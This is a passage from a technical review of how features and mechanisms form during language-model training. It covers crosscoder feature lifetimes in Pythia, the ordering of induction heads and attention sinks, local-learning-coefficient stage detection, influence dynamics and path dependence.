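The paper's main crosscoder for Pythia 1B covers the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The table gives the shares for five of its features and the score each would get from the first and last checkpoints alone. As with the relative decoder norm, a score of 0 means the feature matters only at the first checkpoint, and 1 means only at the last.

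| Feature | What activates it | Shares at 1B, 4B and 286B tokens | Score from 1B and 286B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1067 | The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 3852 | "man", including inside "manned" | 0.52, 0.01, 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 11274 | Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | Undefined |
| 10523 | Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02, 0.68, 0.30 | 0.94 |
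| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 1.00 |

For feature 3852, the score from the two endpoints is 0.46 / (0.52 + 0.46) = 0.47. This is close to 0.5, so a researcher would conclude that the feature had mattered to verb agreement throughout, although it hardly mattered at 4 billion tokens. Feature 11274 has no measurable effect at either endpoint, so anyone choosing features by their effect at those two checkpoints would miss it. The score for feature 10523 correctly suggests that its importance is new, but doesn't show that it peaked at 4 billion tokens and then declined.

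These figures measure how much the model used a feature, not whether the feature was present. Feature 3852 may still have existed at 4 billion tokens while the model used other features instead. The formula also leaves out whether an effect is positive or negative, so a feature that helped early and hurt later could appear to have played a constant role.

Cases like feature 3852 are also unusual. Among the 100 or so features with the largest effects, Bayazit's team found few that mattered at the first and last checkpoints but not in between. These were generally harder to interpret than the others and often responded to random tokens, punctuation or line breaks. The most important features mainly mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many others had scores near 1 for only one of those checkpoints, even though the model's accuracy on the task had levelled off.

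The relative indirect effect tracks these changes better than the decoder norm does. The researchers ablated the ten most important features for each task one at a time and compared the damage at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. On three of the agreement tasks in Pythia, relative damage had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.96 with the relative indirect effect and 0.69 to 0.84 with the relative decoder norm. In OLMo, the decoder norm did slightly better in a few comparisons.

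Other results suggest that the features most important to a task can change during training. Ge's team studied sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where a phrase separates the subject from its verb. Three features that help to mark such phrases were each the largest contributor at different points in training. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit's team counted how many of the ten most important agreement features each pair of languages shared. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion tokens but was much higher by 341 billion, so comparing only the endpoints would miss the initial drop.

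### A small lasting core

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) give a less reassuring picture of persistence in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained a separate dictionary at each of seven checkpoints, in four layers each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. They paired features from neighbouring checkpoints if their activations on the same text correlated at 0.5 or higher. They counted an unpaired feature in the later checkpoint as a birth and an unpaired feature in the earlier one as a death. They excluded features active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens.

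The table converts their totals to rates per 1,000 steps. Each birth or death counts once for every test token involved, so features that respond to many tokens contribute more to the totals.

| Steps | Births, 160M | Deaths, 160M | Births, 410M | Deaths, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,288,000 | 225,000 | 1,414,000 | 306,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 17,000 | 8,600 | 32,000 | 12,800 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 700 | 2,800 | 600 | 1,000 |

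The birth rate falls after step 1,000, by a factor of 75 in Pythia 160M and 44 in Pythia 410M. Part of this drop comes from the spacing of the checkpoints, because longer gaps hide more short-lived features. The second gap is also nine times as long as the first, so the rate would fall ninefold even if both gaps had the same number of births. The number of births still fell by a factor of about eight in Pythia 160M and five in Pythia 410M.

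Stecher's team found only 51 lasting features among the 2,408 active at the end in Pythia 160M, and 49 among the 4,114 in Pythia 410M. A lasting feature had to be matched at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. In Pythia 160M, 37 of the 51 were present by step 1,000 and at every later checkpoint. The tokens that activated these features were largely settled by step 1,000, but their directions kept changing for most of training.

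To test whether the core mattered, the researchers ablated all of it at once. In Pythia 160M this raised the loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90), so the difference is only suggestive. The difference is clearer in Pythia 410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 for the core and 0.14 for the comparison features.

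The researchers call the core a "scaffold", which may overstate the importance of many of its features. In Pythia 160M, 19 of them mostly respond to things like encoding errors and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and ablating these raised the loss by 0.91. Ablating the other 32, which have clearer meanings, raised it by only 0.001. How long an individual feature lasts is therefore not a reliable sign of its importance.

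The size of the core is uncertain too. The researchers report that 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training in Pythia 160M, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. About 3,200 features were active at step 1,000, so roughly 340 of the broadest quarter survived. All of these should meet the definition of the core, which has only 51 members. Perhaps core features had to meet a further condition, but the published definition doesn't explain the gap.

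### Births and deaths that a dictionary can create

Both teams studied Pythia 160M, but Ge and colleagues found that most features last, while Stecher and colleagues found that fewer than half survived, even among the broadest features present at step 1,000. The teams looked at different layers and sets of features, and their methods probably also bias the results in opposite directions.

Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint exaggerates feature turnover. If one dictionary represents a concept with a single feature and the next splits it in two, the old feature may seem to die and two new ones to be born. A small drop in correlation, from 0.51 to 0.49, has the same effect if it crosses the matching threshold. To measure this error, one could train two dictionaries with different seeds on the same checkpoint, match them, and count the apparent births and deaths, none of which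 can be real. Stecher's team repeated their analysis with other seeds and the size of the core changed by no more than 12%, but two cores of the same size can contain different features.

A crosscoder is likely to understate turnover because it has a limited number of features and its loss adds up errors from all 32 checkpoints. A feature that helps at 20 checkpoints usually reduces the total error more than one that helps at a single checkpoint, so the crosscoder is more likely to leave out the short-lived feature. The real rate of turnover may lie between the two results.

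Ge's team tested whether their decoder norms were meaningful. For each feature, they trained a simple classifier at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the feature was active. The classifier's error tended to be higher where the decoder norm was lower (average correlation −0.87). This is good evidence that the features in the crosscoder really became stronger and weaker. The test can't detect features that the crosscoder left out, and it used a small crosscoder with 6,144 features.

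Two smaller problems remain. In rare cases, Ge's team saw very active features split into several similar ones. Their crosscoder also gives absent features a small positive norm instead of zero, so the measured lifetimes depend on the 0.3 threshold.

A feature can also seem to disappear late in training because the crosscoder fails to capture it. When Bayazit's team replaced Pythia 1B's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the model's loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder therefore loses the most information at the end of training.

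The sharpest drop in active features in Stecher's data is hard to interpret. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia 160M fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss on held-out text kept improving. The layer itself also changed by measures that don't depend on a dictionary. The average length of its activation vectors rose from 62 to 99, and their effective number of dimensions fell from 84 to 28.

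But the dictionary had also stopped working. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much dictionary training produced 38 active features instead of 37, so too little training wasn't the cause. The layer did change, but these results don't show that the model lost more than 500 concepts. The drop in active features also inflates the late death rate for Pythia 160M in the table above.

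### Changes that show up without matching features

The evidence for the reorganisation around step 1,000 is stronger, because researchers have also found signs of it without tracking features in the activations. He et al. studied the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. They fitted a crosscoder to the matrix's weights at 32 checkpoints, without running any text through the model. In all three Pythia models they tested, the matrix changed most between about steps 500 and 1,600.

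During the same period, simple classifiers became able to predict from a word's row in the matrix whether the word belonged to a category such as animals. The classifiers didn't use the crosscoder, so the reorganisation is unlikely to be an artefact of the dictionary.

The unembedding also makes it harder to tell when other features form. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B's internal state at step 1,000 favours the wrong verb, "is", when the researchers use that checkpoint's own unembedding, but favours "are" when they use the final model's. The internal state already contained the information needed to choose "are", but the checkpoint's unembedding didn't yet convert it into the right output.

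He et al. then trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. With a higher rate, the matrix developed earlier and the gap between what the model represented and what it expressed closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss. The relative indirect effect depends on the model's output, so it also depends on how developed the unembedding is. Pythia's checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is at about step 500, when the unembedding is starting to reorganise. A feature with little effect at that checkpoint may already be present, with the undeveloped unembedding blocking its contribution.

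Another approach is to measure the overall shape of the activations. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) define a document's dimension as

$$d_C = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr} C^2}$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations for the document's tokens. The top of the fraction is the square of the total variance, and the bottom is the sum of the squared variances along the matrix's principal directions. If the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions, $d_C$ is $k$. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

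The researchers measured this dimension on 96 long documents at 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. It dropped sharply early in training, recovered, and fell again later. They note that earlier work found the same sequence with another measure of dimension. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show a single difference and miss the early drop and recovery.

A second result from the same run shows even more clearly what endpoints can hide. Song's team plotted each model's activations by document dimension and by how easily one document can be told apart from others. Eight trained models from other families were all in the same region of this plot. In Pythia 1.4B, the deeper layers were already in that region at step 0, before any training. They then left it, and most returned between steps 256 and 512, so the untrained and fully trained models look alike by position alone.

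To distinguish them, the researchers had to look at how activations move across the plot from one layer to the next. In the untrained model, movement at one layer tends to continue in the next, but this tendency almost disappears in the trained model. This evidence is from a single training run, so the exact timing could differ in another.

### How much the endpoints leave out

Directness, the ratio of net change to total change, measures how much of the change along a path remains when only its endpoints are compared. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) calculated it for seven models, including three from Pythia and one from OLMo. At eight checkpoints, they split the output of a model's feed-forward layers into components, one layer at a time. They then looked for a small set of components that was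 enough for a particular purpose, such as rebuilding the activations or preserving the model's predictions.

| Quantity followed over training | Median directness | Total change compared with net change |
|---|---|---|
| How much the selection alters the model's predictions | 0.72 | 1.4 times |
| Size of the selection | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Error in rebuilding the activations | 0.46 | 2.2 times |

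By this measure, the endpoints capture most of the movement in the first quantity but less than half in the last. Measurement noise accounts for an unknown part of the gap between total and net change. On the other hand, the study's earliest Pythia checkpoints are at step 1,000 or 10,000, so the figures leave out the most turbulent period. They also describe whole layers rather than individual features.

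The same study suggests that not every birth or death is important. Preserving a model's predictions took the equivalent of only 6.6% of the components, whereas rebuilding the activations took 73%, so much of what a dictionary has to reconstruct may have little effect on the output. The 6.6% is probably too low for a whole model, because the researchers altered only one layer at a time. In one model, 31% of the selections that aimed to preserve predictions kept every component below half strength, which suggests that the model often needed very little of that layer's output.

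How much an endpoint comparison misses depends on where it starts. If the first checkpoint is randomly initialised, most of the middle-layer features in the final model will be new, and a good crosscoder can identify them correctly without showing when they formed. If the first checkpoint comes after the reorganisation, most features it shares with the final model were probably present throughout. Two checkpoints can't establish this, but it is a reasonable assumption for Pythia because Ge's team measured long feature lifetimes.

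The same lifetimes can't show how many features appeared and disappeared undetected. From step 47,000 onwards, the study's checkpoints are about 29 billion tokens apart, so a feature that lasted for 5 billion tokens would have had only a 17% chance of being present at one of them. Even then, the crosscoder might have missed it.

It is riskier to infer that a model used a feature throughout training than to infer that the feature was present throughout, as feature 3852 illustrates. Even if a feature is important to a task at both ends of training, a researcher needs a checkpoint from the middle to find out whether the model relied on it then.

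## The order in which mechanisms form

An endpoint comparison can show that two mechanisms are new, but not which formed first. If five new mechanisms formed at different times, there are 120 possible orders, and the endpoints would look the same for all of them.

The order matters most when one mechanism affects another. The earlier mechanism may be a part the later one needs, as an induction head normally needs a previous-token head. It may also delay the later one or keep it from forming, as in the Omniglot models that fully learned CIWL first and then never developed ICL. Or it may form first just because it is easier to learn, without affecting the later one.

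Timing can rule out some of these relations. If B forms before A in even one run, B doesn't need A in order to form. But if A forms first in every run, all three relations are still possible. To tell them apart, researchers have to change when A forms and see what happens to B.

| Relation | B when researchers block A | B when A forms earlier than usual |
|---|---|---|
| B needs A | Fails to form, or forms badly | May form earlier |
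| A delays B | Forms earlier or more strongly | Forms later or not at all |
| A merely comes first | No change | No change |

Real experiments are harder to interpret than the cases in the table, because blocking one mechanism usually disturbs others. Ablating A in the finished model can't replace these tests, because it shows only whether B uses A at the end of training.

### Dates for induction heads and attention sinks

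Xu measured when two mechanisms formed in the same three models. The table gives the first tested checkpoint at which each model reached a milestone, with the previous tested checkpoint in brackets.

| Model | At least three induction heads | Half of all heads are attention sinks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens (fewer than three at 10 billion) | 264 billion (7% of heads at 117 billion) |
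| OLMoE | 20 billion (the first released checkpoint) | 419 billion (42% at 104 billion) |
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion (none at 1 billion) | 300 billion (46% at 80 billion) |

The second milestone came after about 11.5 times as many training tokens as the first in OLMo, and about 21 times as many in OLMoE. These ratios are rough because the checkpoints are far apart. The true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 26 for OLMo and is at least 5 for OLMoE. The order is the same at any ratio in these ranges, so induction heads and widespread attention sinks are separate events in these two runs.

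The data are less clear about which mechanism *began* first. A threshold of three heads is much easier to reach than one of half of all heads, and 3.5% of OLMoE's heads were already sinks at 20 billion tokens, the earliest testable checkpoint. Xu's figures for OLMo conflict, with one passage placing the first sink at 10 billion tokens and the layer-by-layer counts showing none at 52 billion.

In Xu's main series of Pythia checkpoints, three induction heads and a sizeable group of sinks (11% of heads) first appear at step 3,000. The previous checkpoint is step 512, so either could have formed first. Xu also ran step 1,000 in a separate check on measurement noise, and the strongest head there had an induction selectivity of 125, well above the threshold of 50. At least one induction head therefore seems to have formed by that step, about 2 billion tokens into training. Xu doesn't report the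 number of sinks at step 1,000, but the checkpoint is public, so anyone could count them.

In all three models, sinks appeared first in the middle layers, and the first two layers never had any. OLMoE's third layer didn't have one until about 2.5 trillion tokens, almost halfway through training.

None of this shows whether induction heads help attention sinks form. Testing that would require training a model in which induction heads can't form and counting its sinks.

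### Word forms and word meanings

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared how models learn word forms with how they learn word meanings. For word forms, they gave each checkpoint the beginning of a sentence, such as "I love", and compared the probabilities of a correct ending ("books.") and an incorrect one ("book."). The endings include the full stop because "I love book" could begin "I love book clubs".

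The preference for correct forms levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion training tokens in Pythia, and between 10 billion and 100 billion in Olmo 3. By then, both models gave the correct form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one.

For meanings, the researchers measured how similar in direction a word's embedding at each checkpoint was to its embedding at the end of training. This similarity levelled off much later, after 100 billion tokens in Pythia and at about 2 trillion in Olmo 3. The curves for OLMo 2 were similar. The researchers conclude that models master word forms before meanings.

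The dates for word forms are convincing, but the dates for meanings probably reflect the length of the training run rather than when the model learned the meanings. An embedding that drifts slowly throughout training will be close to its final direction only near the end, however long the run is. The numbers fit this explanation, since 100 billion tokens is a third of Pythia's training run and 2 trillion is a third of Olmo 3's. He et al. also found that Pythia's unembedding already separated categories such as animals from other words within the first few billion tokens, so the embeddings may have kept moving long after the model had learned much of what the words mean.

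### Finding stages without choosing a mechanism first

All these dates depend on a researcher deciding in advance what to look for. Researchers use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to try to find stages of training without making that decision. The LLC is the complexity $\lambda$ that Carroll and colleagues used to explain why a more accurate solution can replace a simple one. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it throughout training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

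The definition starts from a point $w^*$ where the loss is at a local minimum. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ and $m$ are constants and $\lambda$ is the LLC. Consider a model with one weight and a loss of $w^2$. The loss is below $\epsilon$ for all weights between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the valley is flatter, the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. A low LLC therefore means that many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, and in this sense the model is simple.

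Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a transformer, so researchers estimate the LLC with a random walk. Starting from a checkpoint, they repeatedly nudge the weights with random noise, while a pull towards lower loss and a second pull back towards the checkpoint keep the walk nearby. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the walk, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards lower loss. If the walk barely raises the loss, the estimate is low.

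Hoogland and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) over the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. They used plateaus, where the LLC briefly stopped changing, as boundaries between stages. They then checked what else had changed in each stage.

| Steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one (bigram statistics) |
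| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model starts to learn in context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The previous-token heads formed first, as expected. The circuit also began earlier than the table suggests, if we count from when the heads that later formed it started to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream. This happened between steps 900 and 6,500, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of induction.

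Training runs with other random seeds had similar stages. One of the method's weaknesses is that the local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by strengthening the term that pulls the sampler back towards the checkpoint, but the theory still doesn't cover what they measured.

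The direction in which the LLC changes is also hard to interpret. The LLC fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and the researchers don't know why. In a second model, trained on linear regression, the LLC fell over two long stages while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. A change in the LLC can therefore accompany a new mechanism, a simplification of the weights or a loss of robustness, and researchers need other measurements to find out which.

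The LLC is also a single number for the whole model, so it is likely to miss small circuits. Hoogland and colleagues expect it to detect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning. It was useful in their study partly because earlier work on the same kind of model had shown them what to check for.

### Transitions hidden in the average loss

The training loss is an average, so it can hide sudden changes. Suppose a model learns 100 skills one after another, and each causes a sudden drop of 0.01 in the loss. The loss curve will look like a steady decline of 1.0.

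Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to recover these separate drops. They looked at the loss on individual tokens, and then split each token's loss according to the direction in which the weights were moving. The second step is necessary because one token may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. For a token $x$, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

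$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

Each $b$ is a direction in weight space. The first factor is how steeply the token's loss changes in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved in it. In their method, POLCA, the researchers chose directions in which the loss curves most sharply, added a correction for the curvature, and discarded directions that didn't reduce the average loss over training. They then grouped tokens whose losses fell at similar times along the same direction.

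One experiment used a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. The model has to learn to produce each digit of the answer and to carry a 1 from one column to the next. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits fairly well but did not isolate the tokens that depend on carrying.

| What the researchers grouped tokens by | Highest share of carries in any group | Share of groups with a "hidden breakthrough" |
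|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The first column of results probably makes POLCA look somewhat better than it is. POLCA makes a separate set of groups for every direction, so it has more chances to produce one group that is nearly all carries. Still, one of its two most important directions produced a group that was 90% carries, which is hard to attribute to chance.

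The last column is weaker evidence of sudden change than the word "breakthrough" suggests. The researchers date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and count it as hidden if it comes after step 1,000, when the overall loss is flat. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the 36% is evidence that many of these changes happened late, but not that they were sudden.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups based on grammar. One contained places where the next word is "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. The loss on this second group moved in the opposite direction from the loss on a group of similar-looking phrases, such as list items. None of these changes stood out in the ordinary loss.

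POLCA would be hard to use on the public checkpoints of large models. In the addition experiment, the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps, while most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The method also needs a lot of compute to calculate the loss curvature. It is better suited to developers, who can make these measurements while a model is training.

### Examples that help at one stage and hurt at another

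If a model learns in stages, the same training example may have different effects at different times. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. Data attribution means working out which training examples are responsible for something a model does, and the usual methods give each example one score for the whole of training.

Lee and colleagues instead calculated a score at each checkpoint. They used the same kind of random walk as for the LLC and recorded how the losses on two examples, $i$ and $j$, varied together:

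$$\text{influence}(i,j) = -\,\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the influence is negative, which means learning one example helps with the other. If one tends to rise when the other falls, the influence is positive and the examples interfere.

The theory predicts that influence should often spike when the model moves from one solution to another. Suppose the random walk spends a fraction $\pi$ of its time near the old solution and the rest near the new one. Switching between the two adds this term to the covariance:

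$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences in average loss between the two solutions. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the walk divides its time equally and only 0.09 when $\pi$ is 0.9. The spike should be largest for examples on which the old and new solutions differ most, so it can also help to identify what the model is learning. This argument assumes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link to ordinary training is still a gap in the theory.

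The first test used a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. The example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, because both are animals. Later, when the network was separating mammals from birds, "dog" interfered with learning "sparrow".

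To check that these scores reflected real effects, the researchers retrained the network and removed "dog" for 100 epochs at a time. Removing "dog" affected "cat" most at around epoch 6,000, when the measured influence also peaked. The effect on "sparrow" peaked earlier.

They found similar changes in Pythia 14M. The influence between tokens that a model could predict by induction began to strengthen at about step 128, well before induction heads usually appear in Pythia. It kept growing until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training and later interfered with each other, as the model learned to tell them apart.

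Someone who measured influence only in the finished model would therefore conclude that opening brackets make closing brackets harder to learn, even though they helped early in training. Adding up the influence over the whole run can also mislead, because helpful and harmful periods can cancel out.

### Changing the order on purpose

Lee and colleagues used these results to predict when in training extra weight on induction patterns would help a model form induction heads. They trained copies of a 3-million-parameter transformer from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. During one 500-step window in each copy's training, they quadrupled the loss weight of tokens that fit an induction pattern.

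Without extra practice, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra practice in windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. In a window starting at step 2,000, it barely changed the timing, and in the earliest windows it delayed the heads or kept them from forming stably. The influence between induction tokens, measured in the ordinary run, had correctly predicted which windows would help.

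Practice just before a mechanism forms speeds it up, as expected. The harm from early practice suggests that the model has to learn something else first. Previous-token heads are an obvious candidate, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the reason. The researchers also report only one run for each window, so the windows' exact boundaries could differ with other starting weights.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads learn to focus on grammatically related words. This pattern appeared suddenly in all three of their runs, during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the models got much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The researchers also tried to prevent the pattern from forming.

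This timing is consistent with grammar depending on the attention pattern, but doesn't prove that it does. Across a larger set of runs, models with more of the pattern weren't reliably better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention to related words. Aoyama and Wilcox later used a similar penalty in work on human reading times. The table gives average results after 100,000 steps, where lower is better for loss and higher is better for the other two measures.

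| Attention to related words | Loss | Grammar | General language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the researchers penalised the pattern throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar never came. Their conclusion that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong as a general claim, because the models still scored 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. They had learned a good deal of grammar some other way. Because the penalty stayed on until the end, the experiment also can't show whether a model needs the pattern to learn grammar or needs it whenever it uses grammar.

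Rewarding the pattern made it form earlier, but the grammar score didn't change and the model got worse at everything else. So the pattern seems to help with grammar up to a point, after which more of it only displaces other abilities.

The experiments with temporary penalties are better evidence about order. Models that couldn't use the attention pattern started to learn a different strategy at about step 6,000. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, the pattern formed sooner than usual. If they kept it on well past that point, the pattern never appeared suddenly, as it usually does, even after they removed the penalty. Results were worst when they lifted the penalty while the model was partway through learning the other strategy.

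Here, as in the Omniglot experiments, learning one strategy first can keep a model from learning another. Someone with only the finished models would see that some had the attention pattern and others didn't, but not that the difference came from a few thousand steps early in training.

The small advantage of the 3,000-step penalty probably looks slightly larger than it is, because Chen and colleagues picked that length for having the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. With longer training, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

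### Circuits built from earlier circuits

Sometimes a model learns two mechanisms separately and connects them later. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in Pythia 70M. One neuron in the finished model is active on German text. Neurons in later layers recognise the beginnings of common German word sequences and predict how they continue, but they rely on the German neuron to do this. Ablating that neuron more than doubles the loss on the sequences studied.

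The checkpoints show that this circuit formed in stages, although the finished model could suggest that it developed all at once. The model learned to predict the sequences at around the tenth checkpoint, very early in training, and most of the German neuron's ability to detect German developed at about the same time. But ablating the neuron then had almost no effect on the predictions. They came to depend on it slowly, over the rest of training. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, one made from parts that already existed.

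Connecting the parts didn't make the model noticeably better at predicting these sequences. The researchers suggest that the German neuron stops the sequence detectors from mistakenly responding to text in other languages, but they didn't test this.

The researchers chose the German sequences because the finished model relied heavily on the German neuron to predict them. This made it almost certain that the model's reliance on the neuron would increase somewhat during training, and the model may never have come to rely on it for other German sequences. The selection can't explain why the model could predict the chosen sequences without the neuron so early in training.

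The same study found 229 neurons that could accurately identify German text at some point in training, but most lost this ability within a few checkpoints. Ablating most of them made no noticeable difference to the loss, so they may have been by-products of early training that never contributed much to the model's predictions.

The order in which parts develop can also cause temporary mistakes. Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia learns to copy names before it learns to suppress repeated ones. They also tested how the model uses the second "John" in the name task by replacing Pythia 160M's activations at that word with random values of the same size. At step 2,000, the replacement raised the average score gap between the correct name and the wrong one from −0.75 to +0.17, so the model did better without the information. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered the gap from +3.79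 to −0.34, so the model now needed that information to favor the correct name.

This fits their explanation that the head that makes good use of the repetition develops late. But replacing all the activations at a word can't show which piece of information did the harm. Their transplant of the finished suppression head into the early model is more direct evidence, and it also changes the order in which the mechanisms form.

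### Why local statistics come first

Hoogland's small language model learned which words tend to occur next to each other before it learned anything that depends on a wider context. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) offers a theory of why this happens, based on artificial languages whose statistics can be calculated exactly.

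Each sentence starts from one hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three new symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after three rounds the symbols are the words of the sentence. There are eight possible symbols at every level. The model is given only the earlier words and has to predict the last one. Memorising the sentences won't work, because there are about $10^{16}$ of them even counting only those in which every symbol splits into three.

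The easiest clue to the last word is the two words before it. In Parley's main setting, a quarter of all possible three-word groups are allowed. If the last three words form a group, the first two leave an average of about 2.7 of the eight words as possible endings. To narrow the choice further, the model has to infer which hidden symbol produced the group, which requires information from earlier in the sentence.

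The sentences are also ambiguous. Words that look like a group may belong to two different groups, and only the rest of the sentence shows which reading is right. English has the same problem in "The keys to the cabinet", where the noun nearest the upcoming verb is misleading. The inside–outside algorithm, a standard method, gives the best possible prediction for such languages. It combines words into increasingly large units, then uses the whole sentence to correct mistakes about the smaller ones.

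Parley trained transformers on these languages, and their loss fell in steps. The plateaus between steps matched losses calculated in advance for models that use only nearby words, or only some of the levels of rules. Tests of the activations showed the same progression. Early in training, the models used local information and only their first few layers. Later, the middle layers came to represent the deepest hidden symbols, and the layers after them turned these representations back into a prediction of the next word.

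According to the theory, the model learns local patterns first because they are stronger. The last word is closely tied to its neighbours and only weakly tied to distant words, so the model needs more data to detect the distant connections. But the deeper symbols are made up of the shallower ones, so the later stages may also depend on the earlier ones. Both explanations predict the same order, and Parley's experiments don't separate them. A researcher could try to separate them by designing a language in which some distant connections are stronger than the local ones. If the model still learned the local patterns first, the strength of the connections couldn't be the whole explanation.

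## Path dependence: when training history changes the final mechanism

The BERT experiments showed that a few thousand early steps can determine whether a finished model has a particular attention pattern. This is path dependence, a difference in the final mechanism caused by the order or history of training. Researchers can't observe it in a single model, because they need to know how that model would have turned out with a different history.

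### A test for path dependence

The cleanest test is to train two copies of the same untrained model on the same data in different orders, check that they reach about the same final loss, and then compare their mechanisms. The losses have to match because a model that has learned less will probably work differently inside, whatever order it saw the data in.

Transient mechanisms and path dependence can each occur without the other. The Omniglot models of Singh and colleagues got the same final score on the Flip test whether they passed through ICL or learned CIWL first, so the ICL period may have had no lasting effect. Two models could also keep everything they learn and still end up different.

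Random variation is harder to separate from path dependence. A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the shuffling of its data, and runs with different seeds always differ somewhat. An effect of order has to be larger than that:

$$\text{effect of order} = D_{\text{different order}} - D_{\text{same order}}$$

Here $D$ is the average difference between two finished models on some internal measure. "Same order" means the same sequence of tasks or topics, with the examples inside each one reshuffled. Reshuffling also changes the order, so the variation between seeds may include some unplanned path dependence.

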